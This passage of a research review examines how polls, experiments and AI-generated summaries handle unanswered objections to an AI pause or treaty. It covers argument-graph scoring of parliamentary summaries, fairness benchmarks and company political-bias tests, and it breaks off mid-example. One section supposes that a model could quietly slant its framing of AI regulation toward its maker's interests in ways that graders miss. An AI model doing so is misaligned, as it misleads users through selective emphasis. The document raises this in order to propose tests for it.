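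Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) that people become more moderate when they have to explain how a policy would work. Participants rated how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and how strongly they supported or opposed them. They then tried to explain, step by step, how each policy would produce its effects. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their views did not have this moderating effect.

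This seemed like a simple way to get people to notice a missing answer. A supporter of an AI treaty who can't explain how inspectors would find the chips might discover the problem without a critic's help, and so might an opponent who can't explain why inspectors would fail.

Only half of the finding has held up. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close replications with 1,054 participants in total. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Asking people to explain a policy may therefore show them that they don't know how it would work, but not change whether they support it. Keeping the same position isn't necessarily irrational, because people can support a goal and leave the details to specialists.

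### Surveys about an AI pause or ban

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show broad support for slowing or pausing AI, but most don't mention that a pause might be hard to enforce. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of American adults favored a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% were opposed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The academic study *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans, without mentioning how anyone would find the data centers.

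Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported another large majority on September 10. The sponsors didn't unveil the bill until September 23, so respondents must have been reacting to a description of the plan.

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 63% preferred the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, although the description of the ban was nearly identical. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. A campaigner could therefore quote the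 82% and a critic the 21% from the same group of voters.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found a similar pattern with a ban on local data centers. Support fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them. The report says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its questions about banning more powerful AI included no argument against a ban. The 21% therefore doesn't measure how many voters doubted a ban would work, since people who thought it perfectly enforceable could still prefer milder rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

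Some polls do mention China:

- In Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.
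- The AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed.

The first two polls cover a downside of a policy, not whether the policy would work. A voter might gladly accept falling behind China in exchange for safety. But if China then built the dangerous system itself, the voter's country would have lost its lead and the voter still wouldn't be safe. A poll that covers only losing the lead leaves out this possibility. The third poll comes closer to addressing it, but it concerns safety standards and has no version without the objection for comparison.

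The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a survey of Americans by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, which was online by July 2024. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the first group fell to 50% and the second rose to 33%.

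In the same survey, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Because 50% wanted limits, at least 24% must have held both views. Those respondents may have wanted limits for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, or thought that limits at home would help even if China cheated.

The drop from 66% to 50% may overstate or understate the effect of the objection, because the pollsters asked the same people twice. Some people change their answers simply because they are asked again, and others stick to their first answer to appear consistent. Separating these effects from the effect of the objection would require a second group that was also asked twice but never heard about China.

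No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to consider an AI pause or ban with or without an enforcement objection. So there is no good estimate of how much support would remain after people heard that a ban might be unenforceable, or of how much support answering the objection would restore.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could run this experiment in an ordinary online survey. Everyone would read the same description of a temporary ban on training more powerful AI and the same alternative to it. The alternative has to stay the same because changing it moved support by 42 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of six groups.

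| Group | What people read after the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing more |
| 2 | A neutral paragraph about AI |
| 3 | The objection that a country could hide a banned training run in many small data centers |
| 4 | The objection and MIRI's reply, which treats linked chips as one cluster and tracks them |
| 5 | The objection and a fluent reply about how dangerous superintelligence would be |
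| 6 | The objection and a note that a search of named sources found no reply |

The neutral paragraph would show whether reading more text alone changes people's answers. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of the objection, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show how much of that effect a real answer reverses. Group 5 would test whether readers can tell an answer from a dodge. Group 6 would show whether people react differently when someone points out that an answer is missing. That group's note would be untrue of MIRI, so the researchers would have to name sources that don't discuss the problem or use an invented policy in every group.

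Participants should answer at least three questions: whether they support the ban, how likely they think it is to work if governments adopt it, and how dangerous they think advanced AI is. A well-informed reader in group 3 might think the ban less likely to work without thinking AI any less dangerous. If the objection also lowered people's estimates of the danger, they would be treating a doubt about the ban as a doubt about the risk. The researchers could also ask whether the advocate answered the objection, which would measure dodge detection more directly than asking people to recall what the advocate was asked.

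A survey would need about 1,430 people in each group, or roughly 8,600 across all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 67% to 62% between two groups. About 150 people in each group would be enough to detect a drop from 66% to 50%. A typical poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups, would reliably detect only differences of at least eight or nine points, so finding no effect in a small poll would be weak evidence that there is none.

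A second experiment could repeat this with other objections. People may react more strongly to the claim that China will refuse to join, which they have probably heard before, than to a technical point about small data centers. Researchers could also test Liberman and Trope's idea on a real policy by varying whether the ban would begin in one year or ten.

### Short clips and long debates

Rogers and Norton's listeners heard a clip about four minutes long and took a memory test immediately afterwards. A debate about an AI treaty lasts for years, and a journalist or rival may point out a dodge that the audience missed. But the debate may also contain dozens of objections, which would make any single missing answer harder to notice. An experiment with a four-minute clip can't show which effect matters more.

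The studies of two-sided messages have a similar limit. Many tested advertisements or short health appeals, and they mainly compared how persuasive the messages were. In politics, the audience often hears from the other side next. An advocate who ignores an objection might do well until an opponent raises it, and then look evasive. To test this, researchers would have to let the opponent reply and then measure opinions again.

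People in these experiments also couldn't look anything up. Outside the laboratory, if a good answer exists elsewhere, someone who remembers that a speaker dodged a question but never looks for the answer might end up further from the truth than someone who missed the dodge.

People can also notice a missing answer but give it the wrong weight. In the disclosure game, researchers know the secret number and can calculate how far off each guess is. Nobody can do that for a real AI treaty, because nobody knows for certain which objections have good answers. Researchers could instead invent a policy, such as a fishing ban on a fictional island, and decide in advance which objections the advocates can answer. Participants could then browse articles, interviews and speeches, some of which leave those answers out, and estimate the chance that each objection has a good answer.

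## Tests of how AI summaries treat objections

An AI summary of a debate can drop a reply that an advocate gave, so someone who reads only the summary has one more innocent explanation to consider when an objection seems to go unanswered. If a summary left out half of the replies, finding none in it would be weak evidence that no good answer exists. It would lower the chance of a good answer from 50% only to about 40%.

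Researchers have started to measure what AI summaries leave out, but they have mostly counted speakers, opinions or political sides, not objections and replies.

### Debates as argument graphs

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the problem. The researchers turned European Parliament debates and AI summaries of those debates into argument graphs, then compared the graphs.

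In an argument graph, each point is an argument, and each link shows that one argument attacks or supports another. This graph centers on the provisions of a proposal, which are the numbered paragraphs that members discuss before they vote. One provision, for example, would extend the work of the EU's disease agency to non-communicable diseases. A speaker's argument can attack or support a provision or another speaker's argument.

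Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Provisions start at 0.5, so that neither side is ahead. Speakers' arguments all start at 0.2, a value that Cunningham and colleagues chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. A formula then raises or lowers each score according to the arguments linked to it. If the attackers have strengths a, b, c and so on, their combined force is

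A = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)…

Two attackers at 0.2 therefore have a combined force of 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 0.36. Supporters combine in the same way to give S. An argument with base score v ends up with this strength:

- v − v × (A − S), if the attack is at least as strong as the support
- v + (1 − v) × (S − A), if the support is stronger

A provision with one objection and no supporters scores 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.40. With one supporter and no objections it scores 0.60, and with one of each it stays at 0.50. A score above 0.5 means that support for the provision outweighed objections in the debate.

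### What happened to the balance

Cunningham and colleagues scored summaries of two debates written by two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. They checked whether each provision's strength in the summary stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the original, and whether it stayed within 0.1 of the original value. For comparison, they also used BERTScore, an established measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

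| Summary | BERTScore | Provisions on the same side of 0.5 | Provisions within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1, Sonnet | 0.82 | 26% | 52% |
| Debate 1, Haiku | 0.83 | 19% | 30% |
| Debate 2, Sonnet | 0.84 | 53% | 40% |
| Debate 2, Haiku | 0.84 | 47% | 0% |

The four summaries are almost equally good by BERTScore. They differ quite a bit by the other two measures, and none is very good by either. The best one kept the balance of support and opposition for only about half of the provisions.

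The clearest example comes from the second debate, on the EU's internal market and globalization. Provision 15 called on governments to continue a program for better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slight opposition on balance, but 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which had three sentences supporting the provision and one attacking it. Someone who read only that summary would have thought that nearly everyone agreed. Sonnet's summary had five sentences in support and six against, and the provision scored 0.54.

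### How far to trust the scores

Haiku's summary clearly left out objections that Sonnet's included, but the jump to 0.89 probably exaggerates the loss. Three supporters and one attacker, all at 0.2, would give a score of 0.64. The rest of the score must come from other sentences in the summary that strengthened the three supporters.

Loops in the graph of the summary may explain how. In the graph of a debate, an argument can attack or support only earlier arguments, so the links never form a loop, but Cunningham and colleagues allow loops in the graph of a summary. If two sentences at 0.2 support each other, the formula raises both to 0.36, then to 0.49, and eventually almost to 1. A provision with support of 1 and one attacker at 0.2 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.90. Provision 15 scored almost exactly that, and four other provisions in the published sample of seven scored 0.90 in Haiku's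 summary. The paper lists only the sentences linked directly to provision 15, so loops are a likely but not certain explanation.

In long debates the formula has the opposite problem. If each argument has a force of 0.2, twenty objections have a combined force of 0.99 and ten supporters have 0.89. A provision with twice as many objections as supporters therefore scores 0.45, which looks like an almost even split.

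Many provisions end up near 0.5, so even a small change can make them fail the test of staying on the same side of 0.5. Provision 15 failed in Sonnet's summary by moving from 0.47 to 0.54, while another provision passed in Haiku's summary despite moving from 0.53 to 1.00. A provision at exactly 0.5 fails if it moves at all. In Sonnet's summary of the first debate, at least a quarter of the provisions failed despite changing in strength by no more than 0.1.

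The graphs also contain mistakes. To check how well software can find the links, three experts on EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. Two of them judged each pair, and they agreed 76.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.30 and 0.54 depending on the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the graphs, matched the experts' final labels 68% of the time. An answered objection depends on two links, one from the objection to the provision and one from the reply to the objection. If errors are independent, Haiku would get both right 46% of the time.

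The links between attacks and provisions can be loose. For Provision 15, a program for better regulation, the only attack in Haiku's summary was that the proposal might worsen inequality by helping large companies. That objection is to the proposal as a whole and has little to do with the program.

Four summaries of two debates are also a small sample. The newest Claude models in the paper are version 4.5, and Anthropic had reached version 5.5 by October 2026. Cunningham and colleagues prompted the models for "a comprehensive summary" without mentioning objections or balance, so a more specific request might have produced better results. Changing the base score of speakers' arguments to 0.15 or 0.25 made little difference. They present the study as a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that a summary can be close to a debate in meaning while losing much of the opposition, though the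 percentages are much less certain.

### When a reply hardly changes the score

The formula has a more serious weakness for checking whether a summary reports replies correctly. Suppose a proposal for an AI treaty starts at 0.5, and the objection that a country could split its training among small sites starts at 0.2. If nobody replies, the treaty scores 0.40. If an advocate replies with an argument at 0.2, the objection falls to 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.16, and the treaty scores 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.16), or 0.42. If the summary leaves out both the objection and the reply, the treaty scores 0.50.

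A summary that drops the reply or invents one therefore changes the score by only 0.02 and would pass both tests. Leaving out an unanswered objection moves the score from 0.40 to 0.50, which fails the test of sides but is still within 0.1. The same omission would pass both tests if the treaty had more support. With four supporters, the treaty scores 0.62 with two objections and 0.70 with one.

Much of this comes from giving every argument a base score of 0.2. If the objection and the reply both started at 0.8, the treaty would score 0.10 without the reply, 0.42 with it, and 0.50 if the summary omitted both. Someone would then have to decide which arguments deserve 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the base score could depend on how many times speakers made an argument, but repeating an objection doesn't make it better, just as it doesn't in comments on a proposed rule.

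The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed an all-or-nothing rule in 1995. Roughly, an argument is acceptable if it belongs to a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that counterattack everything that attacks them. Under this rule, an unanswered objection defeats a proposal. If a reply attacks the objection and nothing attacks the reply, the proposal is as acceptable as it was before the objection.

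| What the debate contains | Treaty's strength by the formula | Treaty under Dung's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 0.40 | Rejected |
| An objection and a reply | 0.42 | Accepted |
| An objection, a reply and an unanswered rebuttal of the reply | 0.42 | Rejected |
| No objection | 0.50 | Accepted |

Dung's rule separates answered objections from unanswered ones, which the formula barely does. But it gives the same result for an answered objection as for no objection, so it wouldn't detect a summary that left out the whole exchange. It also accepts any reply that nobody has attacked, however weak. If an advocate answered the objection about small sites by describing the dangers of superintelligence, and the software labeled this an attack on the objection, the rule would accept the treaty despite the objection.

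Cunningham and colleagues tried a version of Dung's rule on their four summaries, and all four got a perfect score because no provision was acceptable in either debate or in any of the summaries. With more than 100 arguments in a debate, nearly every provision will face at least one unanswered objection. One is enough to make a provision unacceptable, so adding or removing other objections doesn't change the result.

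Neither method can handle a summary that explicitly describes an objection as unanswered. The graph has no natural place for a statement like "Advocates have no reply to this", because it is a claim about the debate rather than an argument for or against the treaty.

### Speakers whom summaries leave out

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, examined which speakers AI summaries leave out. Five models summarized each of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches in total. Each model used four methods on both the original languages and the official English translations, producing 2,000 summaries.

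To test a summary, they give it and a speaker's name to another model, which extracts everything the summary attributes to that person. They then use BERTScore to compare the extract with the original speech. They call a summary fair if it represents speakers equally accurately regardless of when they spoke, their language or their party.

A toy debate illustrates the advantage of scoring each speaker separately. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. When summaries are scored as a whole, one that swaps John's and Paul's opinions gets 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase gets only 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately gives the swapped summary 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56, which ranks them correctly but by a small margin.

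Speaking order had the most effect on how well the summaries represented each speaker. The Claude models represented early speakers better, while two small models, Gemma3 and Phi4, favored the end of the debate and entirely omitted many people in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect. It helped to summarize each speech separately, then all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, before writing the final summary.

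Speakers of less common languages also fared worse, even when the model worked from the official translation. The Claude models covered left-of-center parties more fully than other parties. The researchers scored omissions and misstatements separately and found that the party difference came mainly from omissions.

A summary of a long hearing might omit an arms inspector's explanation of how to find hidden chips just because it came halfway through. A reader would then see the objection from the opening speech but no answer to it. The inspector's low score on the speaker-by-speaker test would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the missing passage was a reply.

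The test can also fail to detect that a summary left out an objection when the speaker made several other points. If a senator gives five reasons to oppose a treaty and the summary includes four, the senator's score falls only a little, even if the missing reason was the strongest. But the extraction step seems reliable. Three human experts checked extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate and complete.

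### Minority opinions

A good objection may come from only a few people, and summaries of large public consultations tend to represent such people's views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary of the opinions on that question. They rated how well the summary represented their own opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

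Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers looked for an automatic substitute. Ordinary language models predicted the ratings poorly. Their correlation with the human ratings never reached 0.4 on any of the four qualities, and the best model averaged about 0.20. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the ratings reached about 0.48, and they used it to score 18 models. The overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

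To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who didn't, by up to 0.08, which is about the gap in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On how AI had changed people's lives, the difference was about 0.02.

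The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and these again scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 or 0.002, so small group size alone doesn't explain the gaps.

The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something fairly common, often that they weren't sure. Many with unusual opinions didn't realize they were unusual, including someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Someone who objected that a country could split a banned training run among small sites probably wouldn't realize it either. But unusual opinions aren't necessarily important, and the representativeness score treats that objection the same as an unusual response from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

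Fairness here means that a summary captures a minority opinion as well as it captures a common one. A one-page summary of 1,000 opinions can't do that for all of them, and perhaps that shouldn't be the goal, since some readers would prefer a summary that gives each view space in proportion to how many people hold it.

### Fairness in news summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that such definitions conflict in practice. They grouped news articles about the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, had 13 openly available models summarize each group, and measured five kinds of fairness:

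- how many sentences are neutral in tone
- whether left, center and right get equal space
- whether each side's share of the summary matches its share of the articles
- how many of the people and organizations in the articles the summary names
- whether the summary's attitude toward those people and organizations matches the articles'

Suppose seven of ten articles about an AI treaty come from left-wing outlets, one from the center and two from the right. A summary can give each side a third of the space or match the articles' split of 70%, 10% and 20%, but it can't do both. None of the three model families that Huang and colleagues tested did well on all five measures, and the fairest models were usually medium-sized.

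They also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. These changed the first three measures considerably, for better or worse depending on the model. In all three families, though, the prompts made the summaries name fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. This could hurt a summary of an unresolved objection, because a reader who wants to check a reply needs to know who gave it. No prompt improved the fifth measure much.

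The order of the texts made no significant difference in the news study, unlike in the parliamentary study, and it didn't matter in DeliberationBank either. The news articles for each event came to fewer than 5,000 words, and the opinions in DeliberationBank were short. AI summaries may therefore leave out material from the middle mainly when debates are long, which is when people most need a summary.

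A summary could score perfectly on all five measures and still get every objection wrong. Huang and colleagues judge a summary's balance with software that labels text as left, center or right, but an objection about inspecting chips has no obvious political side. They also take each article's politics from a rating of its publisher, so a conservative newspaper's article in favor of a ban would count as right-wing.

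### Company tests of even-handedness

AI companies usually test their models for political bias by asking them questions and looking for differences in how they treat each side. They don't usually start from a source and check what the model left out.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy and another supporting a Republican one. A model then grades whether both responses are equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request.

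On the first of these, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower, with Opus 4.1 the highest at 46%. A model can therefore score high on even-handedness and still leave out the other side most of the time, though that isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the prompts asked for persuasive writing.

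By October 2026, even-handedness scores were close to the maximum. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site found no details of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. It ran its own small test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in which a grader from another company judged between 34 and 36 of 36 pairs to be even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

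In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions.

Neither result shows that a model reports objections accurately. A model could be asked for one essay in favor of an AI treaty and one against it. The essay in favor might never mention what happens if China refuses to join, and the essay against might raise that objection without mentioning the reply that advocates have published. If both essays are equally long, detailed and confident, the pair is even-handed, but anyone who read only one would get a false picture of the objection and whether it has been answered.

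Graders can also miss a dodge, as Rogers and Norton's listeners did. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded 250 prompts and sometimes passed a pair in which one response looked helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. Overall, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test, but graders who agree may both have overlooked the same thing.

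The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to checking for omissions. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The grader checks responses for five kinds of bias. One is "asymmetric coverage", which means a response emphasizes one perspective or omits others when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one side. The other four are presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without a good reason.

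OpenAI scores responses from 0, for no bias, to 1. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These figures combine all five kinds of bias. OpenAI lists asymmetric coverage among the three most common kinds but doesn't give a separate number for it in the text.

The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

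A summary that omitted the main objection to a treaty would fit OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage. Detecting the omission would depend on the grader's own knowledge of the objection, because OpenAI doesn't describe giving it a list of what each answer should contain. The test also excludes web search, so it doesn't measure whether a model that looked up MIRI's draft treaty would correctly report the reply in Article II.

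Instead of using a grader, researchers can ask users to judge the models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many of them seem more neutral. This method works well for finding out whether people trust an answer, but it is unlikely to reveal missing objections, because readers won't notice that an objection is missing if they have never heard of it.

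### Slant toward AI companies

A model could be fair to Democrats and Republicans and still describe AI regulation in a way that suits the company that made it. Anthropic and OpenAI would both lose revenue under a halt, and each wrote the tests of its own models. Those tests compare liberal with conservative views, but the argument over halting AI doesn't divide neatly that way, as David Sacks's complaint about Dario Amodei's plan shows.

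The scores for political even-handedness are therefore not evidence about whether models favor AI companies. The agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders doesn't help much, because both come from companies that a halt would restrict. A shared slant toward the industry would also make their grades agree.

Such a slant might also be hard to recognize. A Claude model could favor Anthropic's position without arguing against regulation. It might call a ban impractical, call having no rules reckless, and present something like Amodei's plan for a slower pace as the sensible middle. Each sentence could be defensible, and a grader looking for liberal or conservative bias would find none. Testing for this slant would require prompts that directly compare a halt with the companies' own proposals, and graders who have no stake in either.

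### Which test would catch which mistake

Three mistakes matter most in a summary of a disputed policy. The first is omitting an objection, such as what happens if China refuses to join a treaty. The second is inventing an answer, such as a claim that advocates have shown satellites can find every data center. The third is calling an objection unanswered despite a published answer, such as MIRI's answer to the objection that training could be split among small sites.

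Cunningham, Cross and colleagues also ran an older kind of test, which checks whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. It uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The table lists this test as "support for each sentence".

| Test | Omitted objection | Invented answer | Answered objection called open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side of 0.5 | Only if the provision changes sides | Rarely | Rarely |
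| Strength within 0.1 | Only if the objection was strong | Rarely | Rarely |
| Dung's rule | Only if no other objection is unanswered | Only if no other objection is unanswered | Only if every other objection is answered |
| Speaker by speaker | If most of what the speaker said is missing | If the summary credits it to a named speaker | Only as a low score for whoever replied |
| Representation of each opinion | If it was someone's main point | No | Only as a low score for whoever replied |
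| Balance of news sources | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Only if one response is clearly weaker | No | No |
| OpenAI's asymmetric coverage | If the grader knows the objection | No | If the grader knows the answer |
| Support for each sentence | No | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the summary states it outright |

The speaker-by-speaker test is the most useful of these for finding omissions, because it starts from what people said and checks whether the summary includes it. It works best when each speaker makes one main point. Checking each sentence against the source is better for the other two mistakes, because it starts from what the summary claims. But the check has to cover the right sources. If the model summarized only a critic's article, "advocates have not answered this" might match the article and still be false.

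The sentence check also flags too many sentences to be much use alone. The four parliamentary summaries scored between 0.56 and 0.69 on it, although they contained no planted false claims. A summary often compresses several speeches into one sentence, and software may not find support for that sentence in any single passage. If the check flagged a third of the sentences in a 30-sentence summary, a person would have to look up about ten sentences to find one invented answer.

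## How to write and score a fair summary of an unresolved objection

To score summaries for fairness, researchers first need a standard for what a fair summary contains. Wikipedia's editors, media researchers and AI companies have all worked on such standards, but mostly for disagreements between points of view, not for objections that may or may not have a reply.

### What existing standards require

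Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, articles should cover every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. What the public or the site's own editors believe doesn't count. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested that if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent people who hold it. He thought the views of extremely small minorities mostly don't belong in Wikipedia.

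An article about an AI halt would easily pass this test if it covered the objection that China would keep developing AI. It might fail if it instead covered the objection that a country could split a training run among small sites, because far fewer people have written about that. But a problem that only a few specialists understand could still cause a treaty to collapse.

The opposite mistake is false balance, which means giving two sides equal space when the evidence strongly favors one. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it, although most climate scientists had rejected the second view. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed that telling readers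 how many experts take each side doesn't fully prevent this problem. Everyone in his study saw those numbers, but people who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling the questions on which experts agreed from those on which they were split.

Specialists have not reached a consensus on whether inspectors could enforce an AI halt, so giving the objection and the reply equal space isn't necessarily misleading. A summary can still create false balance by treating an evasive reply as equal to a serious objection, or by calling a point "debated" after advocates have conceded it.

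The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, says that models should give the strongest arguments for each position (OpenAI, 2025). They should give each position attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. OpenAI treats "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users, and it rejects false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI later added principles for teenage users and said the existing ones would still apply.

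Under these rules, a model should include a serious open objection and state it well. But the passage on objectivity doesn't require the model to report whether anyone has answered it. For example, one of OpenAI's sample answers, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, gives the supporters' case and then the opponents' warning that rich people and companies might move their money to tax havens. It doesn't mention whether supporters have a reply, such as a tax on people who leave the country.

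Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. Anthropic also warns against "excessive caveats" that make an answer longer and worse. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) said political answers should be comprehensive, accurate and balanced. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had instructed Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. Critics could use that test to check whether a summary states their objection fairly. But a summary could pass it for both sides and still not tell readers which objections have replies.

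OpenAI also lets developers and users change its default, although it says outside customization shouldn't introduce biases or omissions into ChatGPT itself. A campaign group could therefore build a chatbot that leaves out the main objection to the policy it supports without breaking either company's rule about balance. The chatbot's users might not know that the default was off.

### Where the standards conflict

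Suppose two engineers have published a strong case that inspectors couldn't find small training sites, while hundreds of commentators have written about China. Under due weight, the engineers would get a clause at most, but they might get a paragraph if the summary were judged by the evidence alone. OpenAI asks its models to consider both acceptance and evidence but doesn't explain what to do when they conflict. Anthropic's goals of being comprehensive and avoiding excessive caveats also conflict when the whole summary has to fit in 150 words.

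These conflicts are mostly about space, and reporting an objection's status takes only a short sentence, such as "Advocates have not replied in the sources searched." A workable compromise is to let prominence decide how much space an objection gets, but not whether it appears. To decide whether to include it, a writer can use the test courts apply to comments on proposed rules, which is whether the plan would have to change if the objection were right. The engineers would then get one sentence, which could still state accurately whether anyone had answered them.

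### A procedure

A writer or an AI system could follow five steps:

1. State the objection in the strongest form that a named source has given it.
2. Give the best reply found, and say who made it.
3. Report the answer status, the sources searched and the date.
4. Say whether the objection affects the risk claim or the remedy claim.
5. Put the critics' own alternative through the same steps.

The objection should come from a source, because a language model can easily invent a stronger one than anyone has made, and readers would then think it was part of the debate. If the best reply comes from someone other than the policy's most famous supporter, the summary has to credit that person.

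The last step is the easiest to forget. If the writer tests only the halt for feasibility, the critics' alternative will look more feasible just because nobody has examined it.

### A worked example

One objection to an AI halt is that a secret project, or one in a country outside the treaty, would defeat it. Advocates answer the two parts of this objection differently. A coalition can threaten a country that openly refuses to join, but it has to find a secret project before it can threaten those running it.

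A summary should also use the word "defeat" carefully. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the world could delay superintelligence by eighty years, "that might well be enough." By their standard, a halt could therefore have succeeded even if a rogue project broke it after eighty years. The objection is strongest when a rogue project could finish soon.

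The same web page says a treaty needs monitoring but doesn't directly discuss secret projects, so the reply to that part of the objection has to come from MIRI's researchers.

Here are three invented summaries. This one omits the objection:

> Advocates want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, which they believe could kill everyone. Inspectors would monitor the chips used to train AI. Opponents say a halt would delay medical advances and other benefits.

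This one treats the objection as decisive:

> Advocates want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. But one secret project or one country that refused to join would defeat it, and advocates have no answer to this. A halt is therefore impossible, and nobody should take the warnings about superintelligence seriously.

This one follows the procedure:

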